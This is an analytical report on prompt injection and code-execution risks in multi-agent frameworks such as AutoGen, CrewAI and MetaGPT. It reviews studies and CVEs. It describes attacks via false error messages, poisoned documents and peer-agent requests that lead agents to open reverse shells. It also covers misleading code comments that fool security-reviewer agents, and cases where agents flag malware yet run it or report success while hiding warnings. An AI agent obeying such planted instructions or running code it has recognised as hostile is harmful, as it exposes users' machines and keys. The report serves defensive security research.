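Promptfoo lists the findings in its catalogue as reported by the paper and notes that independent reproduction "is not documented". That note covers only the catalogue's own records, so someone may have reproduced the results elsewhere. Trail of Bits' demonstrations include no success rates to compare with the paper's.

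*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent designs, including CrewAI and AutoGPT (a separate project from AutoGen), but not AutoGen or MetaGPT. All eight used the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences between the results would reflect the designs. This model, too, dates from 2024, so the test is less current than its publication date suggests.

The tasks were based on 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Each agent had to plan its research, find sources, answer the question and respond to follow-ups. The attacks unfolded gradually over the conversation and fell into 14 classes, including poisoned search results, abuse of code execution and attempts to run up the user's bill.

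CrewAI had a mean security break rate of 0.48 (standard deviation 0.06). AutoGPT had the highest rate, at 0.51, and LangGraph, another library for building agents, had the lowest, at 0.29. CrewAI's rate was substantially higher than LangGraph's, but its difference from AutoGPT's is too small to mean much.

CrewAI's 0.48 and the 45% to 64% from the web-redirect test are rates of different events, though the figures look similar. Puppala and colleagues recorded a break if an agent used a forbidden tool, passed unsafe arguments to a permitted one, obeyed someone without the necessary authority or saved a planted instruction. They also counted a wrong answer if the record of the run linked it to the attack. An agent that repeated a false fact from a poisoned page could therefore add to the rate without running any code.

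Only AutoGPT and CrewAI were rated clearly exposed to code-execution abuse, meaning that these attacks succeeded in at least 30% of runs under standard settings. CrewAI was also the only design rated clearly exposed to authorisation confusion, the attack class that most resembles the confused deputy.

But these marks are hard to reconcile with the paper's averages. Puppala and colleagues give a mean break rate of 0.54 for authorisation confusion. If CrewAI broke every time and the other seven designs stayed below 30%, the mean would be below 0.39. A mean of 0.54 is possible only if it leaves out some designs or includes looser settings. Direct prompt injection has a similar problem, because all eight designs have the mark for at least 30%, but the paper's summary puts "prompt-centric" attacks below 0.20. The marks for single attack classes therefore deserve less confidence than the broad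 finding that design affects security with the model held constant. That finding is plausible, and a partial repeat with a second model preserved the relative differences.

The researchers also ran partial tests of individual design features, which may be more useful to a developer. In two of the agents, they switched off components one at a time. Without persistent memory, successful attacks through poisoned retrieval and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%, which agrees with Trail of Bits' poisoned-memory demonstration.

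A later study tested MetaGPT with some newer models, but against a different attack. *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 12 ways to disguise a malicious link, such as replacing letters with lookalikes or hiding the real destination within a long address. Promptfoo's *MAS Link Deception* lists GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Reasoner and Llama 3 8B as the models in the MetaGPT tests.

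In this test, the attacker controls an agent with few privileges and uses it to persuade the other agents to accept a link. The attack counts as successful if they accept the link, whether or not any code runs. Accepting a link could be the first step of a web-redirect attack, since a system has to reach the hostile page before it can run anything from it. But a high acceptance rate would not show how often the later steps succeed. The test also falls outside the threat model in which every agent is benign, because the attacker controls one of them.

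The best evidence on newer models comes from a competition on indirect prompt injection, which did not test multi-agent frameworks. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user, which the reverse-shell experiment did not require. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

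These rates are far lower than those for the false errors, but the two tests counted different kinds of attempts. The competition counted every attempt, including those by people still looking for an attack that worked, whereas Triedman and colleagues repeated six finished prompts. The concealment requirement lowered the competition's rates further. The lower rates may reflect real progress in the models, but the difference between 58% and 0.5% doesn't measure that progress. The competition's results also don't show how those models would respond as orchestrators that receive a false error from another agent.

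## Why does one agent's refusal not stop the code?

When Triedman and colleagues directly asked their systems to open a reverse shell, those running GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and those running GPT-4o mini 86%. Yet systems running the same two models often ran the attacker's program when given the false errors. Perhaps no agent recognised the program as harmful in many of those runs, but in some, an agent did and the code still ran. Triedman and colleagues describe individual cases of this without giving a rate, so the cases show how a refusal can fail but not how often it does.

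### A refusal becomes an obstacle

In one CrewAI run, the user asked for the contents of a text file. The file-reading agent returned the false error, and the job of running the file went to the Code Executor, an agent with its own model. The Code Executor reasoned that running files from arbitrary locations could be a security risk and that its tool had no access to the file system. Instead, it simulated reading the file by writing and running a few harmless lines that printed a greeting.

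This gave the user no information about the file, so the task was still unfinished. The Code Executor noted a problem with its approach and went back to the original error message. The manager then delegated the job again, this time with an explicit command to run the file. One attempt failed because the system could not find the file, but a later attempt ran the attacker's program.

The paper's main text attributes the security concern to the orchestrator, but in the printed log it comes from the Code Executor, which seems not to have passed it on. The Code Executor's final answer mentions only that it cannot run system commands, and guesses what the file might print. The manager's new order then repeats the attacker's claim as fact, stating that the command "is necessary for reading the content" of the file. Triedman and colleagues shortened the log, so the manager may have seen more than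 this, but the order shows no sign of a warning.

In a multi-agent framework, an agent's refusal goes to an orchestrator designed to finish the task, whereas a chatbot's refusal goes to the user and usually ends the exchange. The orchestrator receives both "I can't do this" and "nobody should do this" as reports that a step has not been completed. An orchestrator built to work around missing libraries and wrong passwords may try to work around a refusal too.

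Repetition also favours the attacker. If an agent refuses a dangerous order nine times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent. An earlier refusal that stays in the conversation could make another refusal more likely. Rewording the order, as the manager did in the CrewAI run, could make refusal less likely if the new wording leaves out the suspicious part.

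A single agent can also reverse its own refusal. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Code* that attacks by malicious users succeeded 1.6 times as often when the model was placed inside a coding agent, because later planning and tool use overturned its initial refusals.

A loop can also keep running when nothing has failed. In an AutoGen run, the user asked what was in a harmless file, and the agents answered correctly. The file-reading agent then said it was ready for the next task, and the coder said it was too. Without a new request from the user, the file-reading agent opened another file in the same folder, which happened to contain the attack. The coder wrote the command requested in the false error, and the executor ran it. A working stopping condition would have prevented this even if no agent recognised the attack.

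### Another agent supplies the code

The coder did refuse in another AutoGen run. The file contained one of the older injection templates, which asked outright for a reverse shell. The coder called the instruction dangerous, told the user not to follow it, and recommended a malware scan and new passwords. The file-reading agent offered to help with those steps.

The executor went next. It was plain software that searched the conversation for code blocks, and when it found none, it posted its standard message requesting at least one. The file-reading agent replied with an example of a reverse-shell command, under a comment warning that the command was dangerous and that nobody should execute it. The executor found this code block and ran it.

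The printed command has placeholders where the attacker's address should be, so it could not have connected to anyone as shown. Triedman and colleagues report that it opened a reverse shell, so they may have edited the log. Either way, the executor accepted a code block that had a warning in its comments. The programs that run Python and shell code skip comments, which are meant for human readers.

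The coder's refusal had little effect because any agent that could post to the conversation could also post a code block. A prompt described the coder's role, but the executor didn't check whether code came from the coder. The agent that posted the code had just read the hostile file.

The executor's standard message made things worse because it describes missing code as a formatting mistake, even when an agent has declined to write it. In a log from the web-redirect test, the false error had reached the group, but no agent had yet written the command it called for. The executor sent the same message asking for a code block, and the coder apologised for the oversight and supplied the command.

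This kind of executor cannot judge the code it receives, so to stop the code, a refusal has to take effect before the code reaches the executor and apply to every agent that can send it something.

### The warning stays in the code

In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the reverse shell as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but did not pass them on to the rest of the system. It reported success to the orchestrator, then executed the code when the orchestrator ordered it to.

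The report of success may have been accurate in the narrow sense that the agent had produced the code. In the terms used earlier, the status report was metadata and the warning was data. The orchestrator chose the next step from the status report and had no particular reason to check the data for a warning.

These runs are also evidence against the idea that better recognition would solve the problem. The agent that wrote the warnings later ran the code itself. It had all the information it needed to refuse, but nothing in its instructions or its tool connected the warnings to the decision to run the code.

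### When another agent asks

A larger experiment appears to show that models drop their guard for one another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, built small applications with LangGraph and another agent library, LangChain, and gave an agent a tool that runs terminal commands. The malicious command unpacked and started a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. It reached the agent by one of these routes:

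- **Direct injection:** the agent received the malicious message as its input.
- **Poisoned document:** the user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document store where the attacker had hidden the message.
- **Request from a peer:** an agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent, which had access to the terminal.

The original version, from July 2025, tested 17 models with one malicious command. Seven ran it when it was injected directly, nine when it came through the document, and 14 when the request came from a peer. The revised version tested 18 models with six prompts, which combined two messages with three forms of the command. One message demanded immediate execution without confirmation, and the other told the model to disregard what it knew and run the command before answering anything.

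| Route | Models that ran the malware for at least one prompt | Combinations of model and prompt in which it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Request from a peer | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues emphasise the percentages in the middle column, which count a model as vulnerable if at least one of six prompts succeeds. That standard is sensible when an attacker can keep trying, and it also explains why the figures rose so much between versions. GPT-4o, for example, resisted direct injection in July but ran the malware for four of the six prompts in the revision. The right-hand column adds up the detailed results in the paper's appendix, and on that measure a request from a peer was only slightly more effective than direct injection.

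The overall difference is small, but it varies widely between models. Llama 4 never ran the malware under direct injection but ran it for four prompts when a peer agent asked. Claude Sonnet 4 went from one prompt to four, and Claude Opus 4 from two to five. In total, six models ran it for more prompts when a peer agent asked, seven for the same number and five for fewer.

### Trust in a colleague, or obedience to a bare command?

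Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security policies depending on where an instruction comes from, rather than what it contains. In the original version of the paper, they argued that only trust between agents could explain the result, because the agents had the same internal structure in every test.

The researchers' own materials show other differences between the tests. The agent that received the peer's request had a standing instruction that included the sentence "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." This defines the agent's job as carrying out what other agents send, so an agent that runs a command from another agent may be following its developer's instructions. The standing instruction doesn't describe the other agents as trustworthy, and it includes a request to complete tasks securely, as do the instructions in the other tests.

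The text around the command changed as well. On direct injection, the model saw the command together with the attacker's demands for haste and obedience, which are good reasons to be suspicious. In the peer test, the calling agent read those demands and passed on only the command. In the paper's example, the receiving agent gets no explanation of where the command came from or what the user wanted. The receiving agent therefore had less reason to refuse, whoever the sender was.

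Two more tests would help separate these explanations. In one, a user would send the bare command to an agent with the same standing instruction. In the other, the calling agent would pass on the attacker's whole message. If the bare command worked as well from a user as from a peer, trust in peers would not be needed to explain the result.

The detailed results also suggest that content mattered. With the message that told the model to disregard what it knew, all 18 models ran the plainest form of the command when a peer asked. Only nine ran a form that disguised the malware as a system process. The route and the message were the same, so trust in the sender cannot account for the difference. (The test recorded only whether the malware ran in the end, so a failure may have been the calling agent's refusal to pass the command on.)

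An experiment with restricted tools supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether a network address responded, and tested three models. Direct injection and the poisoned document could still make all three add a second command to the address. When the request came from a peer agent, none of them did, because the receiving agent used only the address from the request. The researchers then gave the agents a file-search tool with an option for running commands, and the peer agent's request succeeded with all three models.

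The agent seems to be working out what operation it has been asked for and using whatever tool it has, more than deferring to another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the design flaw as "capability implies permission". The experiment is good evidence that an agent with a terminal and very little context will usually run a command from another agent, but weak evidence that models trust agents more than they trust people. *From Monoliths to Swarms* suggests that they might, but that has not yet been tested cleanly. The distinction is little comfort to developers, since an executor in a real framework also tends to receive commands with little context.

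The CrewAI coders were not an isolated case. In 11 of the 80 direct-injection combinations in which the malware ran, the model had identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. All 11 involved open-weight models or Mistral's Magistral, and the applications were built for the experiment, so the proportion may not carry over to other systems.

### Do testers and reviewers help?

If one agent's refusal can fail to stop the others, assigning an agent to check the others' code might help. Many software-writing systems already have testing agents, but a tester that only checks whether a program works may approve working malware.

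In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse to hide malicious functions in ordinary programs, such as a body mass index calculator. All three systems used GPT-4o mini and had agents for design, coding and testing. The 480 test cases paired 40 programs with 12 kinds of malicious behaviour. When a malicious user added the hidden function to the request, ChatDev produced working malware in 93% of cases, AgentVerse in 71% and MetaGPT in 45%. Software quality did not fall noticeably, so there was little for ordinary tests to detect.

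In another test, the user was benign and some of the agents had the malicious instructions. With the most damaging choice of agents, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on ChatDev, 84% on MetaGPT and 45% on AgentVerse. Compromised agents did more harm in the coding and testing phases than in the design phase, so a testing agent can itself be a vulnerability.

In both scenarios the attacker has more control than someone who only plants a web page, and the experiment measured what the systems wrote, not what they ran. GPT-4o judged whether the programs were malicious and agreed with human evaluators about 86% of the time. Within those limits, the results show that giving an agent a testing role does not by itself provide a security check. However, keeping context from later agents seems to have helped the defence in one case. Wang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's better result against malicious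 users to its design, in which only the first agent sees the user's request, whereas ChatDev and AgentVerse broadcast it to every agent.

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, tested reviewers more directly. They used AutoGen to build a lone coder, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester, and had each solve the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The attacker altered the coder's output, either once or in every new version, by inserting a function designed to send the system's password file to an outside address. The attack counted as successful if the function was still in the final code or, in the team with a reviewer, if the reviewer approved the code in the last round.

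| Team | Attack | GPT-4.1 mini | Mistral 7B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Once or repeated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coder and tester | Once | 92% | 27% | 24% |
| Coder and tester | Repeated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Once | 1% | 22% | 20% |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Repeated | 7% | 95% | 96% |

The tester gave no real protection. Its figures were lower with the two small models because those models programmed poorly. Their first attempts often failed the tests, and the inserted function disappeared when the coder wrote a new version. GPT-4.1 mini usually got the program right the first time, so the function stayed in. When the attacker inserted the function again after each rewrite, it survived every time.

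With GPT-4.1 mini, the reviewer cut the success rate of the repeated attack from 100% to 6.71%, or about 11 of 164 problems, even though its instructions were to check the code for correctness, not security. With the small models, it made almost no difference to the repeated attack. A reviewer therefore seems to be about as good as the model it runs on, although the separate Safeguard that Wu and colleagues tested helped the weaker model more.

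With GPT-4.1 mini, the reviewer's approval rate for the altered programs fell to 6.71%, but the system's benchmark score stayed at about 95%. The system must therefore still have produced programs to score after the reviewer's rejections. If a framework hands over the latest version once the permitted rounds run out, as this one did at the testing stage, a rejection may delay the code without stopping it.

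Reviewing also took more time and money. For the full set of problems, the team with a reviewer made about 529 calls to GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 347 for the coder and tester alone. Under the repeated attack, the number rose to 1,153 because the reviewer kept sending the code back.

### Fooling the security agent

Bowers and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a security agent, which inspected only the final code and was told to look for security problems. This added only one call per problem. With GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral, the agent caught every case of a basic injection and wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean programs. With Code Llama, it missed 63% of the injections and flagged more than a quarter of the clean programs. The basic injection in this test included a line that called the hostile function, which may have made it easier to spot than the one used to test the reviewer.

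Misleading comments got the hostile function past GPT-4.1 mini, but scrambling the function to make it hard to read did not. A comment falsely claiming that the function was inactive succeeded in about 2% of cases, and adding a similar comment above the line that loaded a required library raised this to 43%. The most effective comment contained nine example functions labeled safe or unsafe, seven of them incorrectly. It got the hostile function past GPT-4.1 mini in 72% of cases and past Mistral in 87%. The rate was lowest for Code Llama, at 48%, possibly because that model was worse at following examples.

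The security agent failed here much as an orchestrator does when it receives a false error report, because the code it had to judge included the attacker's opinion of that code. In Triedman and colleagues' file attack, the attacker also writes the program and could add comments for a reviewer. The attacker has less control if the coder writes new code after visiting a hostile page, because the coder's model then writes the comments.

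These percentages are averages of only three runs, and each program was a single function of a few lines. Bowers and colleagues expect a hostile function to be harder to find in a real project with many files, although they think larger models or better instructions might improve detection. None of the models they tested was a leading one, even at the time.

Triedman and colleagues also had trouble using a model as a judge. They tried to sort their logs with GPT-4o mini but abandoned the idea because it missed too many attacks. It misjudged the log in which the coder apologised and supplied the command, for example. GPT-4o mini answered no to all four questions about whether the system had recognised the reverse shell, refused to run it, tried to run it or succeeded in opening it.

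## Where do AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT run the code by default?

If no agent or reviewer stops the attacker's program, the damage depends on where the executor runs it. The executor may run it directly on the host (the machine running the framework), run it inside a container, or refuse to run it because the container is missing. Triedman and colleagues' success rates don't distinguish these cases, because their altered executor only logged the attempt. The same program would have had access to a developer's own files under some versions of AutoGen and would have produced only an error message under others.

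A developer can usually choose between these outcomes with a line or two of code, and the default applies if they don't. AutoGen has changed its default more than once and CrewAI has removed its code tool, so the default depends on the version as well as the framework.

### AutoGen's move to Docker

Before version 0.2.8, AutoGen ran code on the host by default. Code execution was enabled in the user proxy, so if a developer created the usual pair of agents and kept the default settings, the user proxy ran any code the assistant wrote, in the same environment as AutoGen. The code was isolated only if the developer chose to use Docker or ran AutoGen itself in a container. Microsoft acknowledged that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk.

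AutoGen 0.2.8, from January 2024, made Docker the default. The change could break existing programs, and the previous version's release notes, republished on NewReleases, included a warning about it. In each round of execution, AutoGen now started a container, ran the code and shut the container down. If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen stopped with an error, as in the share-price example. If AutoGen was itself inside a container, it ran the generated code in that same container instead of starting another.

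Developers could still opt out by turning off code execution for an agent, or by setting use_docker to false for that agent, which sent its code back to the host. The environment variable AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER, a named value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts, did the same for all the agents at once. A reviewer could easily miss this variable because it may be set on the server and not appear in the program's source.

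Microsoft provided these options because it expected that some users, especially those trying AutoGen for the first time, would not care about isolation. But code now ran on the host only if the user chose that. If Docker failed, the system might stop working, but it would not move the code to the host automatically.

### Magentic-One's fallback to the host

Later versions of AutoGen dropped this behaviour in some places. CodeExecutorAgent, their counterpart to the code-running user proxy, has no default executor, so the developer has to supply one, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent*. Microsoft recommends the Docker executor but does not require it.

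Magentic-One, the team with a task ledger that Triedman and colleagues attacked, ran code on the host by default. In a February 2025 note on a code change, in AutoGen's *magentic-one-cli* (2025), a developer wrote that both the MagenticOne class and its command-line program, m1, ran code locally. The developer presumed that this had come from AutoGen's benchmarking code, which already ran inside Docker. If so, the setting was reasonable in the benchmarking code but lost Docker's protection when someone copied it into a program for users' own machines.

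The change moved m1 to Docker. It left the class running code on the host so existing programs would keep working, but marked this behavior as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it. When Triedman and colleagues released their paper the following month, a new Magentic-One team still ran code on the host if the developer didn't choose an executor.

Docker became the default for the class in version 0.7.2, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/autogen python-v0.7.2*. NewReleases also lists a change in version 0.7.5, from September 2025, that added security warnings and defaulted to the Docker executor. But Magentic-One uses Docker by default only if Docker is working. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, a function checks whether the machine has Python's Docker library and whether Docker responds. If both checks pass, it tries to create a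 Docker executor. If either check or the creation fails, it issues a warning and creates an executor that runs code on the host.

The warning can be misleading. If Docker is running but the function can't create the Docker executor for some other reason, it discards the error and warns that Docker "is not available or not running", leaving the operator with no record of the real cause.

The function also selects the executor only once, when the program creates the team. If a server restarts and the agents start a few seconds before Docker does, the team gets the host executor and keeps it after Docker comes up. A developer working on a laptop may notice the warning on the screen, but on an unattended server it goes to a log that may go unread.

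AutoGen also has a public function for the same purpose, create_default_code_executor. It too tries Docker first and then the host, as Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows and Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* documents. MagenticOne doesn't call this function because it has its own private copy of the logic, and CodeExecutorAgent doesn't call it because it takes whatever executor the developer supplies. The public function therefore matters for programs that call it directly. The duplication would complicate a fix, because changing the public function to stop with an error wouldn't prevent MagenticOne from falling back to the host.

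MagenticOne runs code without anyone's approval unless the developer supplies a function that asks for it. Microsoft's documentation for the class warns that web pages may carry prompt injections, and recommends using containers and keeping a human in the loop. On a machine without Docker, the defaults provide neither protection.

### What a program on the host inherits

When Docker is missing, LocalCommandLineCodeExecutor runs the code instead. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local* shows that this executor starts a process for each code block and gives it a copy of all of AutoGen's environment variables. Developers often keep the keys for paid model services in these variables. The code in Microsoft's Magentic-One example contains no OpenAI key, so the key would normally come from an environment variable, which the generated program could read.

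The process also runs under the same user account as AutoGen, because the executor doesn't change it. It can therefore open any documents, saved logins and source code that the user has permission to open. By default the executor starts the program in a temporary folder, and it rejects a code block that specifies a filename outside the working folder. That check doesn't limit which files the script can read or write once it runs.

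A few of the other settings look protective but offer little against an attacker:

- A time limit stops the program after 60 seconds by default. But the executor only ends the process it started, and a hostile program can use those 60 seconds to start another one that keeps running.
- A developer can give the executor a Python virtual environment, a separate folder of installed packages. This prevents conflicts between packages, but the program keeps the same user account and the same keys.
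- The executor deletes the script afterwards by default. That keeps the folder tidy, but an investigator then has to reconstruct the program from the agents' messages, if anyone kept them.

Microsoft's description of the class also says that it compares command-line code with a list of dangerous commands, but the class contains no such filter. Open Agent AI Security (2026), an automated audit, found none in the whole package. An automated audit is weak evidence by itself, but anyone can compare the description with the code below it. Microsoft may have kept the description from an older version and dropped the filter. The file's first lines credit an older AutoGen file as the source, and AG2, the fork that continues the older versions, still has a filter of this kind.

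### AG2's choices

AG2 kept the strict behaviour of version 0.2.8. Its documentation includes Microsoft's announcement, which describes the error raised when Docker is not running and the ways to opt out (AG2, 2024).

AG2's newer ways to set up code execution generally require the developer to choose the environment. AG2's *CodeExecutorFactory* describes a component that creates an executor from the developer's settings and raises an error if they don't name one. A separate tool for running Python can use the system interpreter, a virtual environment or Docker, and the developer must specify which. Developers can still choose to run code on the host, but it doesn't switch to the host automatically if Docker fails.

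AG2 displays a notice headed "Danger" about the risk to the machine for developers who choose to run code on the host. By default, its local executor saves code in the current folder, which may contain the developer's project. AutoGen's newer executor uses a temporary folder by default, and using the current one is discouraged.

AG2's local executor checks command-line code for dangerous commands before running it. AG2 justifies this filter as a baseline for people who can't or won't use Docker, meant to prevent "self-destructive commands". It would help when a model writes a careless command that deletes files, but it's poorly suited to the attacks described so far, because a reverse shell destroys nothing when it starts. An attacker can also do in Python what the filter looks for in shell commands.

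### Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen

Microsoft has since moved development to a successor called Agent Framework. VentureBeat quoted the company as promising bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen, but no new features. The AutoGen repository now carries a notice that the project is in maintenance mode and "community managed going forward". It isn't clear from these two statements who would fix a flaw in AutoGen's executors or change the fallback to the host. Anyone still using AutoGen should probably assume that its current defaults will stay.

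InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026) reports that Agent Framework reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and that its patterns for connecting several agents became stable in June. The framework started without a local code executor, and Microsoft described local execution as planned for later versions in a March 2026 migration guide. Developers could instead attach a hosted code interpreter, which runs code on the model provider's machines, if their account and model supported one.

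This removes AutoGen's fallback, because the new framework has no local executor. It may also lead some developers to a worse solution. If a team moves an AutoGen application to the new framework and the hosted interpreter lacks a file or library it needs, the team could write its own tool to run code on the host, with only the protections its developers thought to add.

In April 2026, Microsoft released a way to run code locally. *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to save time, because the model can write one program that makes many tool calls instead of requesting them one by one. Each program runs in a micro-VM, a very small virtual machine created for that one call. Unlike a container, a micro-VM does not share the host's kernel. The program can still call tools the developer has made available, so what it can affect depends on those tools as well as on the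 isolation.

Developers have to install the feature as a separate package. If the package has no sandbox for their platform, the code won't run, according to Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight*. This behavior is closer to that of AutoGen 0.2.8 than to the later fallback. But Microsoft (2026) still labeled the package alpha, an early test stage, in June, when the multi-agent patterns became stable.

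Agent Framework's agents also keep calling tools by default until they have a final answer, whereas AutoGen's AssistantAgent makes one round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit. This could matter to an attacker because repeated attempts can succeed after an early failure, as the CrewAI run with the evasive Code Executor showed.

### CrewAI's second sandbox

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool also ran code in Docker by default, but if Docker was unavailable, it used a restricted version of Python instead of running the code directly on the host. This sandbox, called SandboxPython, blocked code from loading certain modules, which are Python libraries that give access to files, the network or the operating system. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found a way for code to escape the sandbox.

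The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors coordinate the disclosure of security flaws, notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published note VU#221883 on 30 March. The note lists four flaws, two of which concern where code runs.

CVE-2026-2275 is the sandbox escape. The sandbox's list of blocked modules left out ctypes, a standard Python module that lets a program call functions written in C. The operating system offers many of its services through such functions, including starting other programs, so code in the sandbox could call them directly without using the blocked modules. The flaw mattered when an agent had the tool enabled and the tool couldn't reach Docker.

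CVE-2026-2287 concerns the switch from Docker to the sandbox. According to CERT/CC, CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running and then fell back to the sandbox, which an attacker could escape. CrewAI disputed part of this, saying the tool checked for Docker at the start of every execution. Under either account, if Docker is down, the next program runs in the weaker sandbox. If CrewAI's description is right, the protection could change between two programs in one conversation. A developer might test a system with Docker running, deploy it unchanged, and lose the container weeks later when Docker crashes.

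An attacker could reach the tool through direct or indirect prompt injection, so a malicious web page might have been enough. CERT/CC's summary of the impact lists a sandbox escape as the outcome on machines that use Docker, although both flaws take effect only when Docker is unavailable. CERT/CC may mean machines that are set up to use Docker but where it has stopped running.

The other two flaws expose data. CVE-2026-2286 let an attacker make CrewAI's search tools fetch addresses on internal networks and cloud services, and CVE-2026-2285 let a tool that loads JSON files read any file on the server. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* describes all four flaws as dependent on the Code Interpreter. CERT/CC attributes only the ctypes escape directly to that tool. It attributes the other three to default settings elsewhere in CrewAI, so removing the tool may not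 fix all four.

### Was a documented fallback a vulnerability?

CrewAI first defended the design. It admitted that leaving out ctypes was an oversight and planned to add it to the list. But it pointed out that Docker was the primary environment and that its public documentation described the fallback. It added that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available.

That defence is only partial. Developers who had read the documentation would have known that code might run in SandboxPython, but they would still have had reason to think the sandbox worked. They also could not have told, while the system was running, that the fallback had happened. In the same reply, CrewAI itself called the fallback "silent" and accepted that users might expect Docker's isolation to apply throughout.

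CrewAI promised to block ctypes and related modules and to provide clearer warnings and documentation. It was also considering a setting that would make the tool stop when Docker was missing. In the meantime, CERT/CC advised users to disable code execution where possible, monitor Docker and keep untrusted input away from the agents, which is difficult when an agent's job is to read the web.

On 20 May 2026, CrewAI announced the removal of the tool, including its Docker option and fallback, which went further than the plan. Removing the tool is more thorough than blocking more modules, which would have protected users only until someone found another omission. It also leaves the choice of isolation to the developer and the company that runs the external sandbox. For the two data flaws, CrewAI added checks on file paths and web addresses, which can be turned off with an environment variable.

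CrewAI states in the note that current releases fix all four flaws, but it gives no version number. The note also still includes CERT/CC's earlier statement that no complete patch exists. CrewAI's May statement is the better guide because it is newer and describes specific changes, though CERT/CC does not report having tested the fixes. A company that has pinned its CrewAI version would need to check whether that version still includes the Code Interpreter.

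### MetaGPT's tester and the shell

MetaGPT's tester agent, QaEngineer, ran scripts with subprocess.Popen, a standard Python function that starts another program on the same machine. This function doesn't use Docker, so the tester's code ran on the host unless MetaGPT itself was running in a container.

The flaw in this function, CVE-2024-23750, involves shell metacharacters, which are characters that have a special meaning to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some of them end one command and begin another. If software builds a command from text that someone else can influence and passes it to a shell unfiltered, text meant as a file name can become a second command. MetaGPT passed such characters to the shell, so the QaEngineer could be made to run commands that were not part of the test.

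GitLab lists the flaw with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. It may have given an attacker only modest extra power, because a tester that runs Python programs can already do a lot of harm with an ordinary script. The flaw matters more in a system where someone inspects the scripts but not the commands that start them. Fewer users may also have been exposed than one would expect from the score. If the affected versions had the same start-up settings as the function described earlier, they did not run tests by default.

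Public records differ on which version fixed the flaw. GCVE's *PYSEC-2024-9* (2024) lists 0.6.5 as the fixed version, while GitLab lists every version up to 0.6.6 as affected, with no solution available. Both use the same description, in which the flaw is present "through 0.6.4". GCVE's 0.6.5 may come from someone assuming that the next version after 0.6.4 contained the fix. GitLab's entry may describe the situation in January 2024 without later updates.

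The description supports only the claim that 0.6.4 and earlier are vulnerable. Neither record links to a code change that repairs the flaw, so 0.6.5 is an unconfirmed fix, and it would be safer to treat 0.6.6 as affected too. Anyone still using a version from that period can check the function's code to see whether it passes the command to a shell.

Such a repair would only stop a file name or an argument from turning into a command. The QaEngineer would still run Python that the Engineer wrote, on the same machine and with the same permissions, so an attacker wouldn't need metacharacters if a hostile document influenced the Engineer's code. The repair also wouldn't affect Data Interpreter, which runs its notebook cells through a different class.

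### Semantic Kernel and AutoGen Studio

In a 2026 report on Semantic Kernel, another of its agent libraries, Microsoft described two flaws that let planted text lead to code execution in a single agent. Its example for CVE-2026-26030 was a hotel search agent. The search tool inserted a city supplied by the model into a Python expression and evaluated it, so text presented as a city name could run as code. A filter looked for dangerous names but missed several, and version 1.39.4 of the Python package replaced it with a stricter check that mainly lists what is allowed. CVE-2026-25592 affected the .NET version before 1.71.0, where a function for copying files out of an isolated cloud sandbox was accidentally available to the model. An attacker could have the agent write a program in the sandbox and copy it to the Windows startup folder, so that it would run when a user signed in. The hotel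 agent's search tool could run code even though nobody had designed it as an executor, so a diagram of a multi-agent system that marks only the intended executors may miss other places where code can run.

Microsoft's 2026 report on AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface for building AutoGen prototypes, describes an attack called AutoJack that is closer to the hand-off, although no agent writes or relays the code. An agent on a developer's computer opens a hostile web page in its browser. A script on the page contacts AutoGen Studio on the same computer, and AutoGen Studio starts whatever program the script names. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection because it came from the same machine, which made the browser a confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its access. AutoGen Studio also skipped the login check for that type of address and had no list of permitted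 programs. No model has to be misled by a false error. The agent only has to visit the page, so training it to refuse harmful commands would not help. The maintainers fixed the problem in AutoGen's public code before any packaged release contained the vulnerable part, so it affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the development version during that period.

### Defaults and defects side by side

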